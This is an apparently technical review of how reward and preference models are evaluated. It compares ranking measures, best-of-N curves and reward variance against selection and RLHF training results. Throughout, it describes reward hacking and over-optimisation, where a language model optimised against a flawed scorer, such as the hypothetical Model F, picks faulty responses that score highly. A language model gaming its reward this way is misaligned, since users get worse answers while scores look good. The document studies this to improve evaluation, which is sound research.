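Quality here is measured in standard deviations above the average response. e_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Wen, Lou and colleagues analysed the same model but evaluated the integral for pairwise accuracy numerically, whereas the arcsine formula gives its exact value.

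| r | Pairwise accuracy | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.93 | 1.59 | 2.11 |

Every column rises with r. Tau, top-one accuracy and average regret therefore rank the models the same way, and an evaluator can use whichever needs the fewest prompts. The size of the test lists doesn't matter much. A perfect model would gain e_N, so the recovery rate is r for every N, and a test with four candidates predicts the result of one with 64.

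Even in this favourable case, the winner's score overstates its quality, because the winner tends to be a response whose score was raised by noise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the normal-noise model, the winner's true advantage over the average response is r² times its advantage in score, or about half when r is 0.7. The true advantage still grows with every added candidate.

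### One bad response in a hundred

Real errors can be less evenly spread. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) includes a long reply that fails to answer the user but that every preference model in a group rated positively. Suppose one response in a hundred has a fault like this and is three standard deviations below average in quality.

Model E has an r of 0.7, and its errors are spread evenly across ordinary and faulty responses. Model F has an r of 0.9 on ordinary responses but always gives faulty ones the highest score. Since 1% of responses are faulty, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one faulty response (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so overrating them can lower Model F's pairwise accuracy by only about two percentage points. Model F still orders 84% of pairs correctly, against 75% for Model E.

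In best-of-N selection, Model F returns a faulty response whenever the pool contains one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^N.

| Candidates | Model F returns a faulty response | Average quality, Model F | Average quality, Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.31 | 1.64 |
| 256 | 92% | −2.58 | 1.98 |

On test lists of four responses, Model F scores better than Model E on tau, top-one accuracy and average regret. Model F is also better at best-of-4 selection, and it stays ahead with up to six candidates. Model E is better with seven or more, and with 64, Model F does worse than picking at random. Top-one accuracy on lists of four can't show this reversal, even though it measures only the chosen response, because a list of four rarely contains the response that causes Model F to choose badly.

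The fault is also hard to see in averages. Model F's regret is very large on the 4% of test prompts where it picks a faulty response, so an evaluator who reads the responses with the largest regret would probably notice the fault. This works only if the test contains faulty responses. If one response in 10,000 were faulty, a test with 500 prompts and four responses each would have an 82% chance of containing none, but best-of-1,024 selection would return a faulty response on about 10% of prompts.

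The opposite mistake, scoring a good response too low, does much less harm in large pools. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about models that only label responses right or wrong. Suppose half of all responses are right. A strict model never accepts a wrong response but rejects 30% of right ones. A lenient model accepts every right response and 30% of wrong ones. Both order 85% of right–wrong pairs correctly, counting a tie as half. The results below assume the system picks at random from the accepted responses, or from the whole pool if the model accepts none.

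| | Pairwise accuracy | Best of 4 is right | Best of 16 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 85% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Lenient model | 85% | 76% | 77% |

The strict model needs to accept only one right response, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that it accepts. The lenient model can't improve beyond 77%, because only 77% of the responses it accepts are right.

### Best-of-N curves

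A **best-of-N curve** plots the average true quality of the chosen response against the number of candidates. In the table above, Model E's curve keeps rising, while Model F's peaks at 0.97 with ten candidates and then falls.

The method from *WebGPT* (2021) of running the selection on every possible subset can estimate the whole curve from one pool of M labelled responses per prompt. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a shortcut, which is to sort the pool by the preference model's score instead of listing every subset. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the response in place i has a chance of winning of

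C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

With 16 labelled responses and N = 4, the top response wins 25% of draws, the second 20% and the third about 16%. Multiplying each response's quality by its chance of winning and adding up the results gives one point on the curve.

The right-hand end of such a curve is the least reliable. At N = M, only one draw is possible, so the estimate depends on a single response per prompt. An evaluator who cares about best-of-64 should therefore label well over 64 responses per prompt or use many prompts.

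The measured quality of the chosen answers also depends on which model judges them. *WebGPT* used a second preference model, trained on a separate part of the data, because the model that chose the answers would overrate them. Training on separate data may not fully remove this bias. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 preference models from five versions of a language model that differed only in their pretraining random seed. When one preference model chose among candidates, other preference models built on the same version rated its choices higher than models built on different versions did.

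### What a falling curve shows

Adding a candidate changes the choice only if the new response scores higher than the current winner. A falling curve therefore means that new winners are, on average, worse than the responses they replace. Inaccuracy alone doesn't cause this, since completely random scores would give a flat curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that numerically wrong scores alone don't cause it either, since adding a constant to every true quality leaves the choice unchanged.

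Independent noise can also make the curve fall if it isn't normally distributed. Suppose a model with an r of 0.9 gives a large bonus to a random 1% of responses. The average quality of its choice is 1.36 with 16 candidates, 1.18 with 64 and 0.74 with 256, because a larger set is more likely to include a response with the bonus, and the model then chooses from only those few. With 6,400 candidates, about 64 receive the bonus, and the average quality rises to about 2.1.

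Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point if true quality is bounded and never negative. The curve would then rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, and they call the turning point in the last case the hacking threshold. The theorem seems too broad, because the random-bonus curve in this example turns twice, and it would still do so if the qualities were shifted and capped to meet those conditions. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. An evaluator can't assume this without checking, so a curve measured up to N = 16 doesn't reliably show what happens at N = 256.

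### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when selecting or training harder for a high score makes true quality worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. The smaller models then selected responses.

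True quality, as the large model judged it, first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain over a single response fitted the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √[ln N − (N − 1)/N]

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from what the language model would normally write. It is 0.80 for N = 4, 1.78 for N = 64 and 2.43 for N = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. The researchers chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000 candidates.

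The normal-noise model nearly fits the same formula with β equal to zero. For N from 2 to 1,000, e_N is between 1.28 and 1.33 times d, so the model gives an almost straight line with a slope of about 1.3r. A positive β therefore indicates errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues reason similarly that normal noise alone can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the preference model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. In their experiments, β was smaller for larger preference models.

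In their formula, quality declines gradually after its peak. If the peak is at N = 64, the gain doesn't return to zero until N is about 900,000, whereas Model F's gain returns to zero before N reaches 64.

The 2022 experiments left open whether people would also have seen a decline, because the judge was itself a preference model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided this problem in *From Curiosity to Caution* by using questions with checkable answers. A small language model wrote up to 512 responses to each question, and a publicly available preference model chose one. The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual responses. They trained a second network to predict the preference model's internal representation of ordinary responses, and used its prediction error as the penalty.

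| Share of chosen answers that were correct | Best N | N = 512 | N = 512, score minus penalty | N = 512, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell to a tenth of its peak. Picking the most typical response without using the preference model worked far better, so the highest-scoring responses must have been unusually bad.

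Training the preference model on more data raises the peak gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a larger judge with 70 billion parameters. They tested these models on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest preference model, the logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Under either fit, each further gain requires multiplying the data. Their theory also implies that developers can safely use more candidates when they have more preference data.

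Aouad and colleagues also checked whether the judge's scores followed a normal distribution. On all four prompts they examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The best response in such a pool is probably less exceptional than the normal-noise model predicts, so that model may overstate the benefit of very large N.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show which preference models will select worse responses as the number of candidates, N, grows. Wen, Lou and colleagues plotted quality against N for preference models with similar accuracy and found that some curves were almost flat at large N while others fell. Quality hardly declined for any of the models when the reference model used to score it was trained on clean labels, but it declined for nearly all of them when 15% of the reference model's training labels were flipped. Some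 of that decline may reflect quirks of the reference model rather than faults in the models being tested.

Eisenstein and colleagues' preference models also had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task, the smallest ones averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Yet when two models built on different versions of the language model each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Both choices may have been good, since 16 responses can include several good summaries, but the other models' ratings suggest that each model's own errors raised the scores of the responses it chose. Averaging scores over several preference models reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because all the models shared some errors.

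### Selecting less aggressively

Some systems choose a response at random instead of always returning the top-scoring one. Soft best-of-N picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its score. A large λ approximates ordinary best-of-N, and a λ of zero gives every response the same chance. With λ = 1 and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

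These probabilities are the right discounts for evaluating such a system, and they fall faster than NDCG's usual discounts. Soft best-of-N only partly fixes Model F's problem, because a faulty response still has the highest score and so the highest probability of being chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N on robot-control models with 75 candidates and reported a modest benefit. No value of λ was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

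*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes limiting the damage more directly, with a version of selection that, in its simplest form, returns a random response from those that score above a threshold. If the threshold admits the top quarter of a large pool, selection with Model F returns a faulty response 4% of the time, however large the pool is. This system should be measured by the average quality of the top quarter, as in RETA, not by the quality of the first choice.

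### Test lists that expose faults

An evaluator who suspects a particular fault can put an example of it in every list. If each list of four contained one faulty response, Model F's top-one accuracy would drop to zero. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds a benchmark for AI agents partly this way. Some of its bad examples are natural mistakes by various models, and others come from rules that introduce a specific error, such as a wrong budget figure. A third group consists of high-scoring responses with one small harmful edit, so a preference model can't reject them for poor style. A score on such lists shows whether a model has a fault, but the harm that fault does in use also depends on how often the language model produces such responses. Evaluators should report this score separately from the score on ordinary lists.

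In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) make three recommendations for benchmarks meant to reflect over-optimisation. Good and bad responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness, each test should include many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and the responses should come from a variety of models. They also warn against designing a benchmark only to detect over-optimisation, because the designs that tracked it most closely were worse at predicting some other results.

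Faults that nobody has anticipated are harder to include on purpose, but the preference model's choices can reveal them. An evaluator can generate 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, let the model choose one per prompt, and have people label only the 100 winners. About 47 of Model F's winners would be faulty. Labelling four responses to each of the same prompts would take four times as many labels and reveal only about four faulty choices. But each new preference model chooses different winners, which need new labels, while a fully labelled set can be reused for every model.

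## Which measures predict results in selection and training

The arguments for each measure have so far relied mostly on arithmetic and invented examples. Researchers test them by using several preference models to select responses or train a language model, then checking whether the preference models that score better on a measure also give better results. Most of these experiments compare only a few preference models because each one requires its own selection or training run.

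### Ten preference models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ranking measures. They trained their ten preference models with flipped labels from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, using about 105,000 comparisons. Each preference model served in turn as the reference for the other nine. They optimised a language model against each preference model in two ways, by best-of-1,280 selection and PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

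The result was measured as a share of the possible gain. If optimising against the reference raises average quality by 2 points, and optimising against a tested model raises it by 1.5, the tested model scores 75%. The reference judges quality in both cases.

The table shows how well each measure, computed on lists of five responses, predicted these results. The figures are Spearman correlations across preference models, and the ranges show how much they varied over 64 random draws of the test responses.

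| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Normalised selection value | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson's correlation of scores | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
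| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Measures that emphasise the top of the list had no advantage, even for selection. Normalised selection value and reciprocal rank both depend only on the chosen response, but one came near the top of the table and the other near the bottom of the ranking measures. Their scores differ by 0.016, which is less than the range for either measure.

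Calibration error is the only measure that clearly failed to predict results. It compares the probabilities implied by a model's scores with how often the model is right. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a model can be badly overconfident and still select well.

The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because they cover only the choice of test responses. Every draw uses the same ten preference models and the same prompts, and each correlation uses nine tested models at a time. PPO adds further variation. The main experiment gave a correlation of 0.61 between accuracy and PPO results. A separate test of drift penalties on the same preference models gave 0.48 with no penalty, which appears to be the same set-up. Given that gap, a difference of 0.02 between two measures means little.

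The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of measure. Wen, Lou and colleagues computed accuracy on the original pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark with one good and one bad response per prompt. Its correlation with selection results was 0.753, higher than any measure achieved on the lists of five newly sampled responses. For PPO, the original pairs did worse than the lists, with a correlation of 0.610.

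### Why the measures may have tied

Random label flipping may explain why no measure stood out. A flipped label is as likely to involve two good responses as two bad ones, so the errors probably fall fairly evenly across the ranking. In the normal-noise model, evenly spread errors make every sensible measure rank preference models in the same order, and the measures differ only in how much data they need. This explanation is an inference, since the paper doesn't examine where the errors fell.

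The table gives the inference some support, since accuracy on a single pair had the lowest correlation and the widest range of the ranking measures. But the errors can't have been entirely even, because quality fell at large N for nearly all the tested models when 15% of the reference's labels were flipped, and normal noise alone would not cause that.

The same paper also compares two other groups of preference models, one varying in size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and the other in the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted selection results much less well in the second group, and the researchers suggest that those models may have been too similar to one another. They did not repeat the comparison of measures on either group, so a measure of the top choice could still do better when some models, like Model F, overrate a few bad responses.

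### More responses or more prompts

Ranking five responses instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and results from 0.635 to 0.656 for selection, and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Some of that gain comes from having more data, so Wen, Lou and colleagues held the total number of responses constant and varied the number per prompt. Using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts generally predicted results better, although the advantage shrank as the total grew. Beyond about 5,500 responses, extra data hardly raised the correlation, so sampling noise was no longer the main reason that accuracy predicted results imperfectly.

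Under a fixed annotation budget, longer lists had a clear advantage only for selection. Even for selection, the benefit of each extra response fell quickly when the budget was small.

These results fit Kim and colleagues' advice to include many comparisons in each test. Their study starts from the weak correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of optimised language models.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts. Wen, Lou and colleagues split theirs into five categories and found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with selection results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. A developer who wants to select answers to mathematics questions should therefore test on mathematics prompts. For PPO, however, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15. The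 researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training because a single language model learns from all of them.

### Middle ranks for selection, high ranks for PPO

The same researchers also tested which part of the ranking was most informative. They sorted many responses to each prompt by the reference's scores and divided them into bins. They then built test pairs, each with one response from a higher bin and one from a lower bin, and checked how well accuracy on those pairs predicted results.

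The most informative pairs for best-of-1,280 selection contain a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contain a high-ranking response and a middling one. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from how the rankings are used, since selection returns only the top response and PPO training rewards all of them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each method optimises. PPO without a drift penalty pushes the language model toward responses that the reference ranks very highly, so the preference model has to rank those responses accurately. Best-of-N selection optimises less strongly, so they expect accuracy on mid-ranked responses to matter more.

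The explanation works better for PPO than for selection. In the normal-noise model, even if a preference model's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the response it ranks first out of 1,280 averages about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 5% of the pool, so the winners aren't middling responses. Pairs of middling and poor responses may instead have been the right difficulty to separate the better preference models from the weaker ones, but that wouldn't explain why PPO gave a different pattern.

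The finding is some evidence against weighting the top of the list heavily to predict selection results, at least when errors are spread evenly. It offers more support for weighting the upper half of the list to predict PPO results, but the two measures in the table that do this, NDCG and reciprocal rank, predicted those results no better than tau did.

### Nine preference models and 12,190 votes

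That experiment used only preference models as judges, but Frick and colleagues had people judge language models trained using nine well-known preference models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every preference model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a lower-ranked response picked at random became the "rejected" one. They then trained nine copies of the language model, one for each preference model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

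Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained language models and three untrained ones over six days in September 2024. Among the trained models, the one trained with the preference model Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored lowest, at 1172. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, this gap means that the first would win about 56% of votes against the second. The untrained Llama scored 1178, above four of the nine trained versions, though all four were within the margin of error of about 10 points.

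Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these scores best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the results. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they judged each preference model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt instead of by its average. They suggest that the language model can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

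With only nine preference models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried 12 measures on 12 kinds of data, and the best of so many combinations will look better than it is. The result is better evidence that accuracy on human votes has some value than that it beats every alternative.

### Why tau did badly in the same experiment

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho had almost no correlation with training results. This finding alone might suggest that rank correlation is a poor way to evaluate preference models.

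But these correlations compared two rankings of 20 language models, not rankings of responses to a prompt, and a preference model can do better on one than on the other. When both were used as judges with the same instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 65.7% of votes and had a tau of 0.91 over the 20 language models, while GPT-4o agreed with more votes (67.7%) but had a lower tau (0.86). Training uses the judgments of individual responses, so a measure that averages over those judgments omits the information that matters most for training.

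Each vote compares two responses, so average tau for the responses to each prompt would be accuracy on another scale and would have the same correlation with the results. The experiment's best predictor is therefore equivalent to average tau for ranking responses, even though tau for ranking language models is one of its worst.

### First choices in the DPO experiment

Frick and colleagues also tested several measures on questions with checkable answers. Three came from best-of-N curves with up to 32 candidates: the highest point on the curve, its value at 32, and the average squared gap between the chosen response and the best one available. Another was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. They also computed pairwise accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

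The area under the curve and pairwise accuracy, which both compare pairs of responses, predicted training results better than the best-of-N measures did. This is surprising because the best-of-N measures evaluate a preference model's first choice, and on average the model could influence training only through that choice. The researchers picked the rejected response at random from the other responses, regardless of how the model ranked them.

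Noise may account for some of this. At 32 candidates, the best-of-N result depends on one choice per prompt, while pairwise accuracy averages five comparisons. Nine preference models may also be too few to tell these correlations apart. Frick and colleagues suggest a different reason. They note that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses and may not push the language model far enough to expose the faults that best-of-N curves reveal. They expect best-of-N measures to be more useful with training methods more prone to over-optimisation.

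### Best-of-4 accuracy and 113 preference models

Malik and colleagues tested many more preference models, but only for selection. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are real, previously unpublished requests to chatbots, which reduces the risk that a preference model has already seen them. The final score is the unweighted average of six scores, made up of top-one accuracy on each of five subsets and a separate score for the Ties subset.

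In a check of the benchmark, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 preference models then picked one response per prompt. The correlation between the preference models' benchmark scores and the average quality of their picks was 0.87.

This is good evidence that a test with four candidates can predict selection from 16. It doesn't show that top-one accuracy predicts selection better than pairwise accuracy, because the researchers didn't score the same responses both ways. A rough comparison is possible because they give scores on several benchmarks for 17 of their own preference models. Across all 17, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.92 for RewardBench 2 and 0.99 for pairwise accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes. Both figures are higher because the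 researchers included three deliberately bad models, trained on flipped preferences. Without those three, the correlations are about 0.66 and 0.88. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the difference between the correlations may not be due to the measure, but the comparison gives no sign that a test of the top choice is needed to predict best-of-16 results.

The result also depends on the language model that generates the responses. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that it made little difference which one a preference model picked. A benchmark score will predict the benefit of selection less well when nearly all the candidates are good.

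### Where PPO results stop improving

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 preference models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the preference models shared its lineage and had been trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Training with each of these raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, and the highest average came from the one with the second-lowest score.

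The other preference models did worse, although some had excellent benchmark scores. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training.

| Preference models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with matching lineage and prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
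| Two with matching lineage but different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based preference models had the best results in selection but barely improved the language model in training. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated the candidates for selection and was also the starting point for PPO, so these models were clearly able to rank its better responses above its worse ones before training began. The weak training results must come from something this ranking doesn't capture, such as how widely the scores are spread or how the preference model scores responses that appear only later in training.

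The choice of models can even reverse the apparent relationship between the benchmark and PPO results.

| Preference models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three trained on flipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine with matching lineage and prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The first row mainly shows that a very poor preference model gives very poor results. The correlation in the second row is negative because the Llama-based models have the highest benchmark scores and some of the lowest PPO scores. In the third row, the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, so the sign of the correlation has little meaning.

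The way the researchers reported PPO results may have hidden some differences between preference models. They tried several training settings and kept the best checkpoint (a saved version of the language model) for each preference model. If a weaker preference model caused quality to fall late in training, an earlier checkpoint would still score well.

RewardBench 2 recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring preference model instead of using the model itself. A developer would apply the same data and settings to a preference model built from the language model that needs training. The other accuracy benchmarks tested, including the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, also predicted PPO results poorly, so changing how the four responses are scored is unlikely to fix the problem.

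### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues) gives a theoretical reason why ranking measures can fail to predict the results of training. For best-of-N selection, a preference model that orders every pair correctly is optimal because it always picks the best available response. In training, such a model can do worse than one that orders many pairs incorrectly.

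Suppose a language model writes the four responses A, B, C and D equally often. One preference model ranks them perfectly, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Model 3, which reverses the order below first place, scores A at 9, D at 2, C at 1 and B at 0. A simple form of reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how far its score is above or below the average.

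| Score minus average | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Model 3, large gaps | 6 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Model 3 pushes the language model toward A forty times as hard. It ranks the other three responses in completely the wrong order, but this does little harm because training makes all three less likely. With limited training, the language model writes better responses under Model 3 than under the perfect ranking.

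The relevant quantity is the **reward variance**, which is the variance of the preference model's scores over the responses that the language model actually writes. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

if everything else stays fixed. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies however accurate the preference model is. A second theorem goes further and proves that a perfectly accurate preference model can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that an almost completely inaccurate one produces quickly. The proof constructs an inaccurate model that gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, as Model 3 does. This theorem uses a simplified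 language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

Multiplying every score by 30 would solve the problem in the example, and developers usually put scores on a common scale before training. Rescaling isn't always enough, because a preference model's scores may vary widely overall but differ only slightly among the responses this language model tends to produce.

Group relative policy optimisation should be less affected, because it divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the example, A would get 1.34 under the perfect ranking and 1.70 under Model 3. The theorems concern training without this division.

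Ranking measures cannot detect low variance in the scores, whether they give more weight to the top responses or treat all pairs equally. Shrinking the gaps between scores leaves the order unchanged, so tau, top-one accuracy and NDCG stay the same. Pearson's correlation for each prompt also stays the same if all the gaps shrink by the same factor.

### Variance and accuracy in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing preference model as the judge of true quality. They trained five new preference models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth ranked responses in exactly the same order as the judge, but with much smaller gaps between scores.

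| Share of prompts with the language model's own responses | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Exact order, small gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the language model's responses | 66% | 66% | 64% | 62% | 59% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the public dataset | 63% | 73% | 76% | 75% | 76% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models did better than training directly on the judge's own scores, which had a variance of only 0.26. The advantage didn't last through longer training, where true quality stopped rising sooner under the imperfect preference models and could fall.

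After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and accuracy on the public dataset −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These negative correlations are largely due to the sixth model, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the other five, accuracy on the language model's own responses and variance give the same ranking, so either could explain the results. The experiment confirms that low variance can slow training even when the preference model is accurate. It does not show that variance usually predicts results better than accuracy does without a model designed this way.

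High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public preference models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it produced the largest gain in the scores it assigned, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best preference model also differed between language models, as the theory predicts.

### Whose responses to test on

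Accuracy on the public dataset was misleading in that experiment because the dataset's responses differed from the ones the language model wrote. Of the five preference models, the one trained only on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset and the least accurate on the language model's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that preference models with this pattern of accuracy trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

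Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the same question with flipped-label models and found a weaker effect. They measured accuracy on responses from four language models, including the one they later optimised.

| Source of the test responses | Correlation with best-of-1,280 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the model they optimised) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
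| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The language model's own responses gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for selection, but each figure has a range of about 0.04, so only the gap with Vicuna is large. Kim and colleagues instead recommend taking responses from a variety of models. That suits a public benchmark, which has to serve developers with many different language models, but a developer with only one to train can test on that model's own responses.

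Measuring reward variance on those responses needs no human labels. The developer samples several responses to each training prompt, scores them with each candidate preference model, puts the scores on a common scale, and compares the spreads. Personalized RewardBench (2026) compared its pairwise accuracy with best-of-16 and PPO results for only six preference models, too few to show how much variance would improve on predictions made from accuracy alone. Testing that would require many preference models that differ in both variance and accuracy, with a separate training run for each.
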